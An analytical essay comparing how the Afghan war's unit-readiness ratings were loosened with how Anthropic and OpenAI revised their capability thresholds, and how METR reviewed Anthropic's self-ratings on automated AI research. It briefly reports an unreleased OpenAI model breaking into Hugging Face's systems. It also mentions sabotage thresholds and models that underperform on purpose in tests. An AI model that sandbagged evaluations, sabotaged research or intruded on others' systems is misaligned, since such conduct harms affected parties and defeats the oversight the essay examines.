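In April 2012 the Pentagon reported that 15 of 219 army units and 39 of 435 police units had the top rating, and that the numbers had risen. Three months later, Johnson and Pickup told a House subcommittee that the move to "independent with advisors" had also lowered the required levels of personnel and equipment. A top-rated unit now needed at least 75 percent of its authorised levels, down from 85 percent. They said this change was partly responsible for the rise in top ratings, as was the removal of some requirements for validating units.

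They took that explanation from the Pentagon's own report (Department of Defense, 2012). A heading in the report's executive summary read "Increasingly Independent, the ANSF [Afghan National Security Forces] Continues to Make Progress". The Pentagon had disclosed the changed standard, but someone who read only the headings would have seen progress.

US officials denied that they had made the test easier. One told reporters that the standards were "more realistic, but not less rigorous", according to The Express Tribune. The Pentagon said the new titles better reflected how foreign troops now worked with Afghan units. The joint command answered that a change in title does not "equal a change in definition", according to a SIGAR report reproduced in emptywheel's blog post *SIGAR* (2013). The command also set up a working group to make the assessments more uniform.

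In its 2014 audit, SIGAR listed and compared the standards behind every grade in every version. It concluded that the standards for the overall grade had "generally remained consistent", which supports the command. But the thresholds had changed in some of the 14 areas.

The second grade, "effective with advisors", kept its title, but its equipment threshold fell. The rules of September 2010 required an army battalion to have more than 85 percent of its authorised critical equipment, while those of August 2011 required at least 75 percent. A hypothetical battalion with 160 of its 200 authorised items, or 80 percent, would have been 11 items short under the 2010 rules. With the same equipment, it would have passed under the 2011 rules with ten items to spare.

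The police training threshold, by contrast, became stricter. In April 2010 a police unit could get the third grade for training if more than 33 percent of its people had been through basic training. From July it needed at least 50 percent. A unit with 40 percent would have lost the grade even if its number of trained officers had not changed. The command therefore did not lower every threshold, which gives some support to its claim that it was correcting inflation.

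The command's point about titles is true, but GAO had objected to a change in the percentages as well as the name. The overall standard may also have changed in August 2011. "Without assistance from coalition forces" and "can call for coalition forces when necessary" are different requirements, although SIGAR thought the versions broadly consistent. However, the advisers used the figures to inform their judgement of a unit's overall grade, so a lower equipment threshold did not automatically give a unit the top rating.

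Neither GAO nor the Pentagon said how much of the rise came from the new standard. Someone with the unit data could have estimated it by applying the old percentages to the 2012 figures and counting how many top-rated units fell short. This estimate would still have missed the effect of looser validation. Under the milestones, a separate team had checked army units before they received CM1, although by February 2010 the coalition had moved four of its seven teams to training work.

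The new title may also have changed how Afghan units behaved. If some had been holding back for fear of losing their mentors, they had less reason to do so once the top grade's name mentioned advisers. Top ratings could then have risen without the units improving or the raters becoming more lenient. This is a guess, but it follows from what SIGAR had found about CM1.

The new title was arguably more accurate, even if the standard fell. Many Afghan units relied on the coalition for air support and medical evacuation, so "independent" had always overstated what they could do alone, and "independent with advisors" at least included some of the help. But the coalition's stated goal was still a force that could operate without help, and the scale no longer had a grade for that.

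### The units nobody rated

The grades and their definitions did not change from August 2011 until the command dropped the CUAT in July 2013, but during that time the coalition was withdrawing troops and had fewer adviser teams to rate Afghan units. The counts below are from SIGAR's 2014 audit, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | Police, Jan–Apr 2012 | Police, Apr–Jul 2013 | Army, Jan–Apr 2012 | Army, Apr–Jul 2013 |
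|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated units | 65 | 64 | 20 | 93 |
| Other rated units | 277 | 52 | 180 | 102 |
| Units not assessed | 24 | 401 | 4 | 121 |
| Top-rated, as a share of rated units | 19% | 55% | 10% | 48% |
| Top-rated, as a share of all units | 18% | 12% | 10% | 29% |

The number of top-rated police units fell by one. Their share of the units that advisers had rated nearly tripled, from 65 of 342 to 64 of 116. Their share of all police units fell by about a third, partly because the total grew from 366 to 517. An official could have used the same table to report that police performance was flat, much better or worse.

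None of those three answers is really right, because nobody knew how good the unassessed units were. In early 2012 this hardly mattered, since the share of police units deserving the top grade was between 18 percent, if none of the 24 unassessed units deserved it, and 24 percent, if all of them did. By mid-2013 the range was 12 to 90 percent.

SIGAR's totals do not follow individual units from one period to the next, so they don't show which units the advisers had stopped rating. The remaining ratings would have made the police look too good if advisers had left the weakest and most dangerous districts first, but too bad if they had left strong units to operate on their own, as the coalition did under the milestones.

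Before April 2010, the Pentagon's practice of reporting unassessed police units as CM4, the lowest grade, had distorted the figures in the opposite direction. The Pentagon had given Congress ratings for as many as 559 units, although advisers were working with and rating only 229 in March 2010. SIGAR recommended a separate category for unassessed units, and the CUAT had one. This was more accurate, but it also made those units easy to leave out of the percentages.

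The army's figures are more encouraging. Advisers rated 200 army units in early 2012 and 195 in mid-2013, and the number with the top grade rose from 20 to 93. The definitions did not change in that period, so neither a new title nor a lower threshold can explain the rise. The units may have improved, the advisers may have become more generous, or they may have been rating a different set of units. SIGAR did not test the units itself, so its audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

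It did find reasons to doubt the grades. The instructions did not specify how much evidence an adviser needed to support a grade. Advisers in the north often answered the assessment questions with just "yes" or "no", while those in the west wrote long answers that sometimes did not address the question.

New adviser teams tended to grade a unit lower than the team they had replaced. Officials said this was because the new teams hadn't seen what their predecessors had. But the departing team may just as well have grown too fond of a unit it had spent months training. Some regional commanders reviewed assessments to prevent unjustified drops in grade. The joint command also checked the reasons for every change of grade, up or down, but didn't have the staff to check unchanged grades. An adviser therefore had to justify lowering an inflated grade but not repeating it.

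### From public ratings to secret ones

In July 2013 the joint command replaced the CUAT with a monthly report on brigades and regional commands. Its leaders had found the old tool hard to read, inconsistent and not useful. The new grades ran from "fully capable" through "capable", "partially capable" and "developing" to "established". Advisers now rated how well units used their people and equipment in combat, which was arguably a better thing to measure than stocks of equipment. But nobody could continue the old trend line, because the grades, the units assessed and what the ratings measured had all changed at once.

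Another system, introduced in January 2015, put "sustainable" at the top. "Fully capable" became the second grade and "capable" the third, much as "effective with advisors" had dropped a place in 2010. By May 2016, the requirements for a "sustainable" rating included three straight months at "fully capable", a sensible response to units that reached the top and fell back. But the system covered only headquarters, and SIGAR noted in 2017 that the US military had cautioned that it was not meant as an assessment of the whole force.

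By then the public could no longer follow the ratings. Thompson (2014) wrote in *Time* that American taxpayers had for years been able to track the progress of the forces they were paying for. Grades for individual units had been secret under the CUAT, but the coalition had released summaries. In October 2014 SIGAR reported that the joint command would classify future assessments as well.

The last public figures were already hard to interpret. In April, five of the 18 regional parts of the police were rated "fully capable" in training, but in July only two were. The World's *NATO has suddenly classified details Afghan military and police capabilities* (2016) raised the possibility that the coalition had changed its methods between the two reports, though the police may also have got worse. Classifying the figures might have kept useful information from the Taliban, but national totals would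 have told them little about which unit to attack. Classification also made it harder for outsiders to notice another change in the scale.

Afghan forces collapsed in August 2021 as US troops left. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) identified six short-term causes, starting with the American decision to withdraw, and eight longer-term ones, including corruption, badly prepared advisers, the forces' dependence on US support, and poor oversight and assessment. In SIGAR's view, the military had come to use the changing assessment systems to create an "illusion of progress". The Pentagon and the State Department refused SIGAR access to their staff for the inquiry, and the Pentagon disputed some of the report's conclusions.

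There are good reasons to doubt that accurate ratings would have saved the Afghan army, and SIGAR did not argue that inflated ones caused its collapse. Leaders already had plenty of warnings about logistics, desertion and corruption, many from SIGAR's 2010 audit. James Mattis, a retired general and former defence secretary, told SIGAR that "strategy, more than metrics, drove things". Another senior official thought that good metrics had been impossible, because troop numbers, violence and control of territory were all misleading.

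Under the coalition order of November 2009, a battalion could be rated CM1 even if it needed foreign aircraft. It could therefore have fully deserved the rating and still been unable to hold its ground without them. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2019. It limited them after signing an agreement with the Taliban in 2020, and SIGAR counts this among the events that led to the collapse.

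## Have AI labs changed their thresholds as models came near them?

The coalition in Afghanistan relaxed some of its requirements while it was trying to get more units to the top grade. An AI lab has the opposite incentive, to keep its models below a capability threshold, because a model that crosses one needs costly safeguards and may be delayed until they are ready. A lab that wanted to avoid this would raise the threshold, or leave it in place and require less of itself once a model crosses it. Either change is a loosening. A tightening lowers the threshold or requires more of the lab after a model crosses it, and a clarification chooses between two readings of the same words.

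To judge a change to a threshold, an outsider needs to know what changed, whether the threshold became looser or stricter, how close a model was to it, whether the lab disclosed the change, and what reason it gave. Closeness is the hardest of these to interpret. Loosening a threshold looks suspicious when a model is about to cross it, because a lab gains little from loosening one that all its models are far below. But labs also find flaws in a definition by trying to apply it, and they only have to apply it carefully when a model is close. Both honest repairs and self-serving changes will therefore tend to happen as models approach a threshold.

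Whether a threshold change is a repair or drift has to be judged by the lab's reason for it. If the reason would have been just as good a year earlier, when no model was near the threshold, the change is probably a repair. It is probably drift if a model that would have crossed the threshold under the old wording doesn't under the new, and the lab thought of the reason only when that model arrived.

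Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their frameworks while they had models at or near a threshold. These two cases don't show what Google DeepMind or other labs have done with their frameworks.

### The numbers in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained several numbers that an outsider could have held the company to. A model needed ASL-3 protections if it succeeded half the time on a listed set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. It also needed them if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks.

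Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and also whenever their "effective compute" had grown fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in technique.) The tests were supposed to include a sixfold safety buffer, so if a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, they should trigger at 100. A model that passes at 99 units would next be tested at 396, still well short of 600.

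Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer and the fixed list of tests, and instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. The company explained that tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also doubled the maximum time between rounds of testing to six months, because the three-month deadline had forced its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

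Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had broken some of the old rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late. It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and some tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way to track whether it was following them.

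On balance, the change was a repair, since Anthropic still placed all its models at ASL-2, the level below, and nobody could have measured the buffer properly in 2023. Anthropic is still open to criticism for missing a deadline by three days and then giving itself three more months. The change also made compliance harder for outsiders to check, because they could see whether tests were late or a buffer was missing much more easily than they could judge whether an argument was good enough.

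In the same version, Anthropic changed the self-replication threshold to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer automatically require ASL-3. The company said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now thought the original level was too low to justify ASL-3. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research.

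### How the wording changed

Anthropic's two main thresholds cover help with weapons and automated AI research. The table below paraphrases four versions.

| Version | Help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Substantially increases the risk of a deliberate catastrophe (any type of user or weapon) | No threshold yet |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Significantly helps them make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Lower: does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Higher: two years of progress in one |
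| 3.0, February 2026 | The same, but only for chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unchanged from 3.0 | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or doubles the pace of progress under certain conditions |

Version 3.0 narrowed the weapons threshold by leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons and adding a condition about how much damage the weapon could do. In an appendix to version 2.2, Anthropic had also set the online resources of 2023 as the baseline for judging how much a model helps attackers. The current definition gives no baseline year. That could matter later, because a new model adds less to what attackers can already do if they have other good models.

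The narrowing has so far had little practical effect on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already had models under ASL-3 protections by then, and it promised in version 3.0 to maintain or improve those protections.

The higher weapons threshold has changed more often. In 2025 it covered models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. In February 2026, Anthropic redefined it as significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The current version, from May 2026, requires the model to stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19.

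The change from February's definition to May's loosened the threshold in one respect and tightened it in another. A model that saves an expert team months of work on something far worse than COVID-19, but can't replace the missing specialist, could cross February's threshold but not May's. A model that does replace the specialist, for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, could cross May's but not February's. In its change log, Anthropic says only that the new wording should "better track the threat model of concern", which is too little for an outsider to tell whether the change fixed a flaw in the threshold.

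Anthropic's plans for a model that crossed the higher threshold changed more clearly. In 2025 the company expected to require ASL-4 protections, which would include security against theft by states. Since February 2026 it has planned protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers about detecting such threats early. It now recommends security against theft by states for the whole industry.

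### Eight days before ASL-3

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added the higher weapons threshold and split the research threshold in two, which did part of what the old promise required.

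On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made one change, to a footnote on the ASL-3 security standard. Until then, the standard had required protection against theft by anyone on Anthropic's staff except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, the employees best placed to steal the model weights. Anthropic defined them as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

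Anthropic explained that the weapons threshold is about large numbers of unskilled people getting hold of an unguarded model. The company thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's protections) than through theft. Only a relatively small number of employees could steal the weights, so in its view they did not change the risk much. The threshold for automated research was mostly about a model committing sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

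The argument is plausible, but an insider who put stolen weights on the internet would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not undo this with a later patch. Anthropic could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it revised the ASL-3 standard and set out which attackers the standard covered, but it did so only when the standard was about to apply.

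This is the clearest case of drift in Anthropic's record. Days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard but kept the label. Much the same happened in Afghanistan, where the rating "effective with advisors" kept its title but required less equipment. Anthropic disclosed its change, calling it "a minor revision", but someone who read only that Claude Opus 4 had ASL-3 security would not have known that the standard had just become narrower.

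Anthropic had already narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. In its 2023 policy, it promised that even states would be unable to steal a model's weights "without significant expense". By version 2.2, the standard no longer required protection against state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic.

### The disappearing researcher

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that this was getting harder to establish with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold in version 3.0 of its safety framework and kept only the higher one.

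The timing of the threshold's removal looks bad, but Anthropic continued most of the work the threshold would have required. It had called for ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage reports for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 also introduced a threshold for sabotage, which applies as soon as it is plausible that a widely trusted model could do irreversible harm.

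Replacing the test was at least partly a fix, because Anthropic could no longer apply it with confidence. But the policy no longer requires Anthropic to decide whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, so the public has lost a plain answer to that question.

The higher threshold was also less clear than it looked. Version 2.2 estimated that effective compute for the best models had grown 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in one would mean growth of roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35). Version 3.0 replaced this with a sentence about compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles the pace of progress or that it doubles how much each researcher gets done. Researchers could become twice as productive well before progress became twice as fast, because progress also depends on other things, such as the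 supply of chips.

In April 2026, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 of its policy that the pace of progress must double to meet the threshold, which is harder than doubling the alternative measure. Anthropic wrote on its website that this did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's change log, it broadly repeated this but acknowledged that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

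In July, version 3.4 addressed cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools kept it constant, the tools would have doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the company wants to catch the start of a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and each gain leads to a bigger one. Progress must therefore double, or look set to double, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be a large part of the reason.

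Both clarifications make sense given what the threshold is for. But each time, Anthropic had two readings to choose from, and it chose the one under which a model would cross the threshold later. Version 3.4 does at least include a second way to cross, which version 3.0 lacked. A model also counts if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost.

### What crossing a threshold obliges Anthropic to do

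The biggest change in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was to the consequences of crossing a threshold. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it promises only to try to get those recommendations adopted.

Anthropic's position on competitors had already been moving in this direction. In 2023 it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but the company would consult governments first. By May 2025, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and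 so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 no longer requires a rival to act first. Anthropic argues that if one lab pauses while others continue without strong protections, the most careless labs set the pace of AI development and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

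Anthropic still makes some firm promises to delay. If it is about to build a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can show that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, which is presumably the case that worries people most. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

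*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, predicted that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It argued that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2025 footnote supports the claim about warnings, but the 2023 policy mostly doesn't, because its exception covered an imminent catastrophe, not ordinary competition.

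The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was cautiously sympathetic. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI welcomed the new Risk Reports and the published roadmap of safety goals, but noted that both still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It also worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements.

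The US Navy in Japan kept its rule that ships needed valid certifications but sent ships to sea without them. Anthropic changed its rule and explained why. That is more honest, and it isn't drift in the usual sense, since nobody who read the new policy could think that the old promise still held. But the change loosened the policy substantially. The company offers marked-up comparisons for some of its smaller revisions, including versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for version 3.0. A comparison of two such different documents might have been unreadable, but without one, readers had to notice for themselves that the research threshold was gone or rely on the company's summary.

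Anthropic has promised to try to avoid making its roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", but its policy contains no equivalent promise for its capability thresholds.

### What OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the online AI policy collection AGORA. The framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons.

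The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only two capability levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it, and one rated Critical also needs safeguards during development.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that one could call the two lower levels non-functional, since everyone accepted that OpenAI could release a Medium model and any decent model would soon be at least Medium. But it argues that the levels still helped people think about how capable different models were. This seems right, because without them a model's rating no longer shows how far it is below High. The broad bands in US readiness reports had a similar problem. Dropping the levels made OpenAI's reporting less informative, but it did not loosen the threshold, because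 High became no harder to reach.

OpenAI also changed its categories. The three it now fully tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It split the old autonomy category and moved self-replication and long tasks done without human direction to a list of subjects for further research. That list also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. Persuasion is neither fully tracked nor on the research list.

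OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, severe and measurable, offers attackers something that older tools could not, and does harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI explained that its understanding of the autonomy risks was not yet mature enough. That is a reasonable ground for not setting a precise threshold, but as a result, a risk that is hard to measure drops out of the ratings whether or not it is getting worse, much as morale was missing from the Pentagon's reports to Congress.

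The research list still places some demands on OpenAI. For example, if a model shows signs of underperforming on purpose in tests, OpenAI should find a way around this or assume the worst plausible result. OpenAI also still addresses persuasion in a separate document, *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a risk tier for "harmful manipulation".

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's framework had a similar footnote a month later.

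OpenAI wrote that its models had not yet been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. The new version tightened some parts of the framework and loosened others at a time when OpenAI expected its models to become capable of posing severe risks soon.

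### A model reaches Critical

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical post, noted in its summary of the 2025 version that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. The framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is a good rule in principle, since it gives the lab a strong reason to specify those safeguards early.

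The rule became relevant in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework to bring together its new safeguards and reflect future models' capabilities. It cited both Astra and a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite of the company's main safety document just as its models were approaching or reaching the document's thresholds.

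On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing framework, the first of OpenAI's models to do so. OpenAI started rewriting the threshold 11 days after Astra may have crossed it, which fits the pattern of drift almost perfectly, but the company did not wait for a new definition before rating the model.

OpenAI's next steps are harder to classify. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. Many other Astra projects had also stopped until they could meet new security requirements. Some Astra training and testing already met those requirements, and OpenAI did not say it had stopped that work. It described these measures as slowing down rather than halting.

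Whether this followed the framework depends on whether the new requirements were the "specified safeguards" that the 2025 text left undefined. If they were, the company set the conditions for continuing when it already had a model they would apply to. That isn't drift, because there was no earlier standard to depart from, but the company was in much the same position as Anthropic in May 2025.

On 28 September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, covers safeguards at each stage from research to release. When a new Preparedness Framework replaces the 2025 version, an outsider can test it by checking whether Astra would still be Critical under it. If Astra would not be, OpenAI will need a very good reason for the change.

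### Which changes were drift?

| Change | Direction | Was a model near? | Drift or repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Oct 2024: fixed tests and sixfold buffer dropped | Loosening | Not by its own ratings | Repair |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024: self-replication no longer triggers ASL-3 | Loosening | Not by its own ratings | Repair of a stopgap |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024: AI research threshold added | Tightening | Not by its own ratings | Neither: a new threshold |
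| Anthropic, Mar 2025: promise to define ASL-4 in advance dropped | Loosening | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Mar 2025: higher weapons threshold added | Tightening | Not by its own ratings | Neither: a new threshold |
| Anthropic, May 2025: insiders with access to weights excluded | Loosening | Yes, days away | Drift |
| Anthropic, Feb 2026: entry-level researcher threshold dropped | Loosening | Yes | Partly repair |
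| Anthropic, Feb 2026: sabotage threshold added | Tightening | Yes | Repair |
| Anthropic, Feb 2026: commitments become plans and recommendations | Loosening | Yes | Neither: an openly weaker promise |
| Anthropic, Apr and Jul 2026: meaning of doubled progress settled | Clarifying, towards the laxer reading | Probably | Repair |
| Anthropic, May 2026: higher weapons threshold redefined | Both | Unclear | Unclear |
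| OpenAI, Apr 2025: Low and Medium levels dropped | Loosening of reporting only | Yes | Neither |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025: persuasion and some other risks no longer tracked | Loosening | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025: safeguard requirements strengthened, by its own account | Tightening | Yes | Repair |
| OpenAI, Aug 2026: rewrite announced | Not yet known | Yes | Depends on the new text |

Only one change in the table is plainly drift, though reasonable people could classify several others differently. Both labs have disclosed a good deal, and Anthropic usually explained its changes in the same document that made them. The coalition in Afghanistan did less to explain itself when it renamed its lowest grade "established". The record doesn't support the claim that labs quietly move a threshold whenever a model gets close to it.

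The timing of the changes still follows a pattern. When Anthropic added its research threshold in 2024 and its higher weapons threshold in 2025, it thought none of its models would cross them, so the additions required little of it at the time. The insider exclusion and the weaker promises of February 2026 came when the old rules were becoming burdensome, or soon would be. The main exception is the sabotage threshold, which Anthropic added when its own models were already close enough to need a written case.

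## Have AI labs rated their own models too favourably?

A lab can apply a threshold generously without changing it. Outsiders rarely catch this because they see the verdict but only part of the evidence. The best documented case is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. METR reviewed Anthropic's verdicts on this threshold twice in 2026, both times with access to evidence the public had not seen.

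A rating is too favourable if the evidence the lab had at the time didn't support it, even if the rating turns out to be right. A rating that was reasonable when the lab made it can look foolish a few months later because the models have improved.

### What counts as a doubling

Under the policy in force since July 2026, models cross the threshold if they could replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI.

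In Anthropic's example of the doubling, more computing power and better algorithms each triple effective compute in a normal year, so it grows ninefold. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year, as much as it normally would in two. The new pace must be double the fastest earlier pace that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic calls the doubling "a potential early warning" in a passage from its August report, which the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The catastrophe it fears is a runaway, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development until effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. METR evidently meant the doubling when it wrote in November of an "early warning threshold". The policy has no lower threshold to warn that the doubling is approaching, though Anthropic writes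 that adding earlier ones may be sensible.

How early the warning comes depends on how fast effective compute normally grows. If it grows ninefold a year, a thousandfold increase in one year would amount to a little over three years of progress, so the pace would double before reaching that point. But at the 35-fold rate that Anthropic estimated in 2025, doubling the pace would already put growth in the range that Anthropic describes as a runaway.

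### Sixteen members of staff

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It argued that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not replace even an entry-level researcher and was therefore far from replacing all of them.

Anthropic's tests no longer clearly showed that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. The model came close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite. In another it scored 0.613, but only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence. So the company relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level colleague within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Staff said that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by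 itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that this survey evidence was inadequate. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 percent, so even 16 honest answers of "unlikely" could not support a rating of "very low".

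Not all 16 ticked it, either. Five gave more worrying answers at first, and Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they had meant. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50 percent. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR objected to the miscount and expected Anthropic to correct it.

Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that anyone had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But nobody asked the other 11 whether they too had misunderstood the question. Some regional commanders in Afghanistan similarly reviewed assessments to prevent unjustified drops in grade. If raters have to defend only their unfavourable ratings, some of those ratings will disappear even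 when everyone is honest.

The survey's wording may have pushed in the same direction. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the safeguard level that a worrying answer might trigger. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these minor problems.

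It was more concerned about a gap in the argument, because AI could speed up research enormously without replacing every researcher. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become dangerously fast even if people still chose the direction. The threshold in force that February was about fitting two years of progress into one, so the pace mattered more than whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been "relatively steady" over the last year or so, but it said it had low confidence in that estimate.

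The same 16 people also estimated how much the model raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or a doubling. The February wording could be read as requiring only that researchers get twice as much done, and on that reading the median would have put Anthropic right at the threshold. Staff are poor judges of their own productivity gains, as METR knew from its trials with software developers. Their estimates are therefore weak evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic was relying on the same people's judgement for reassurance that it had not.

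METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic made its rating in February, so the company was right but more confident than its evidence justified.

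### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering its models up to 15 July. It raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low", and was less confident in the new rating. The size of that change is hard to judge because, as thezvi notes, "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as staying at "low", an understandable mistake because the February report also used plain "low" in its text.

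It was easier to judge whether a model could replace the research staff. Anthropic's CoBench test measures how often a model can find the root cause of technical problems that the company has already solved. The strongest model in the report, the unreleased Model 2, scored 62.8 percent, up from 54.8 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85 percent. The company could still have chosen the wrong test or the wrong threshold, but outsiders can hold it to the figure it stated.

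Anthropic was much closer to doubling its research speed. In its public report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR later read the private version, and Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Privately, the company put its central estimate just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

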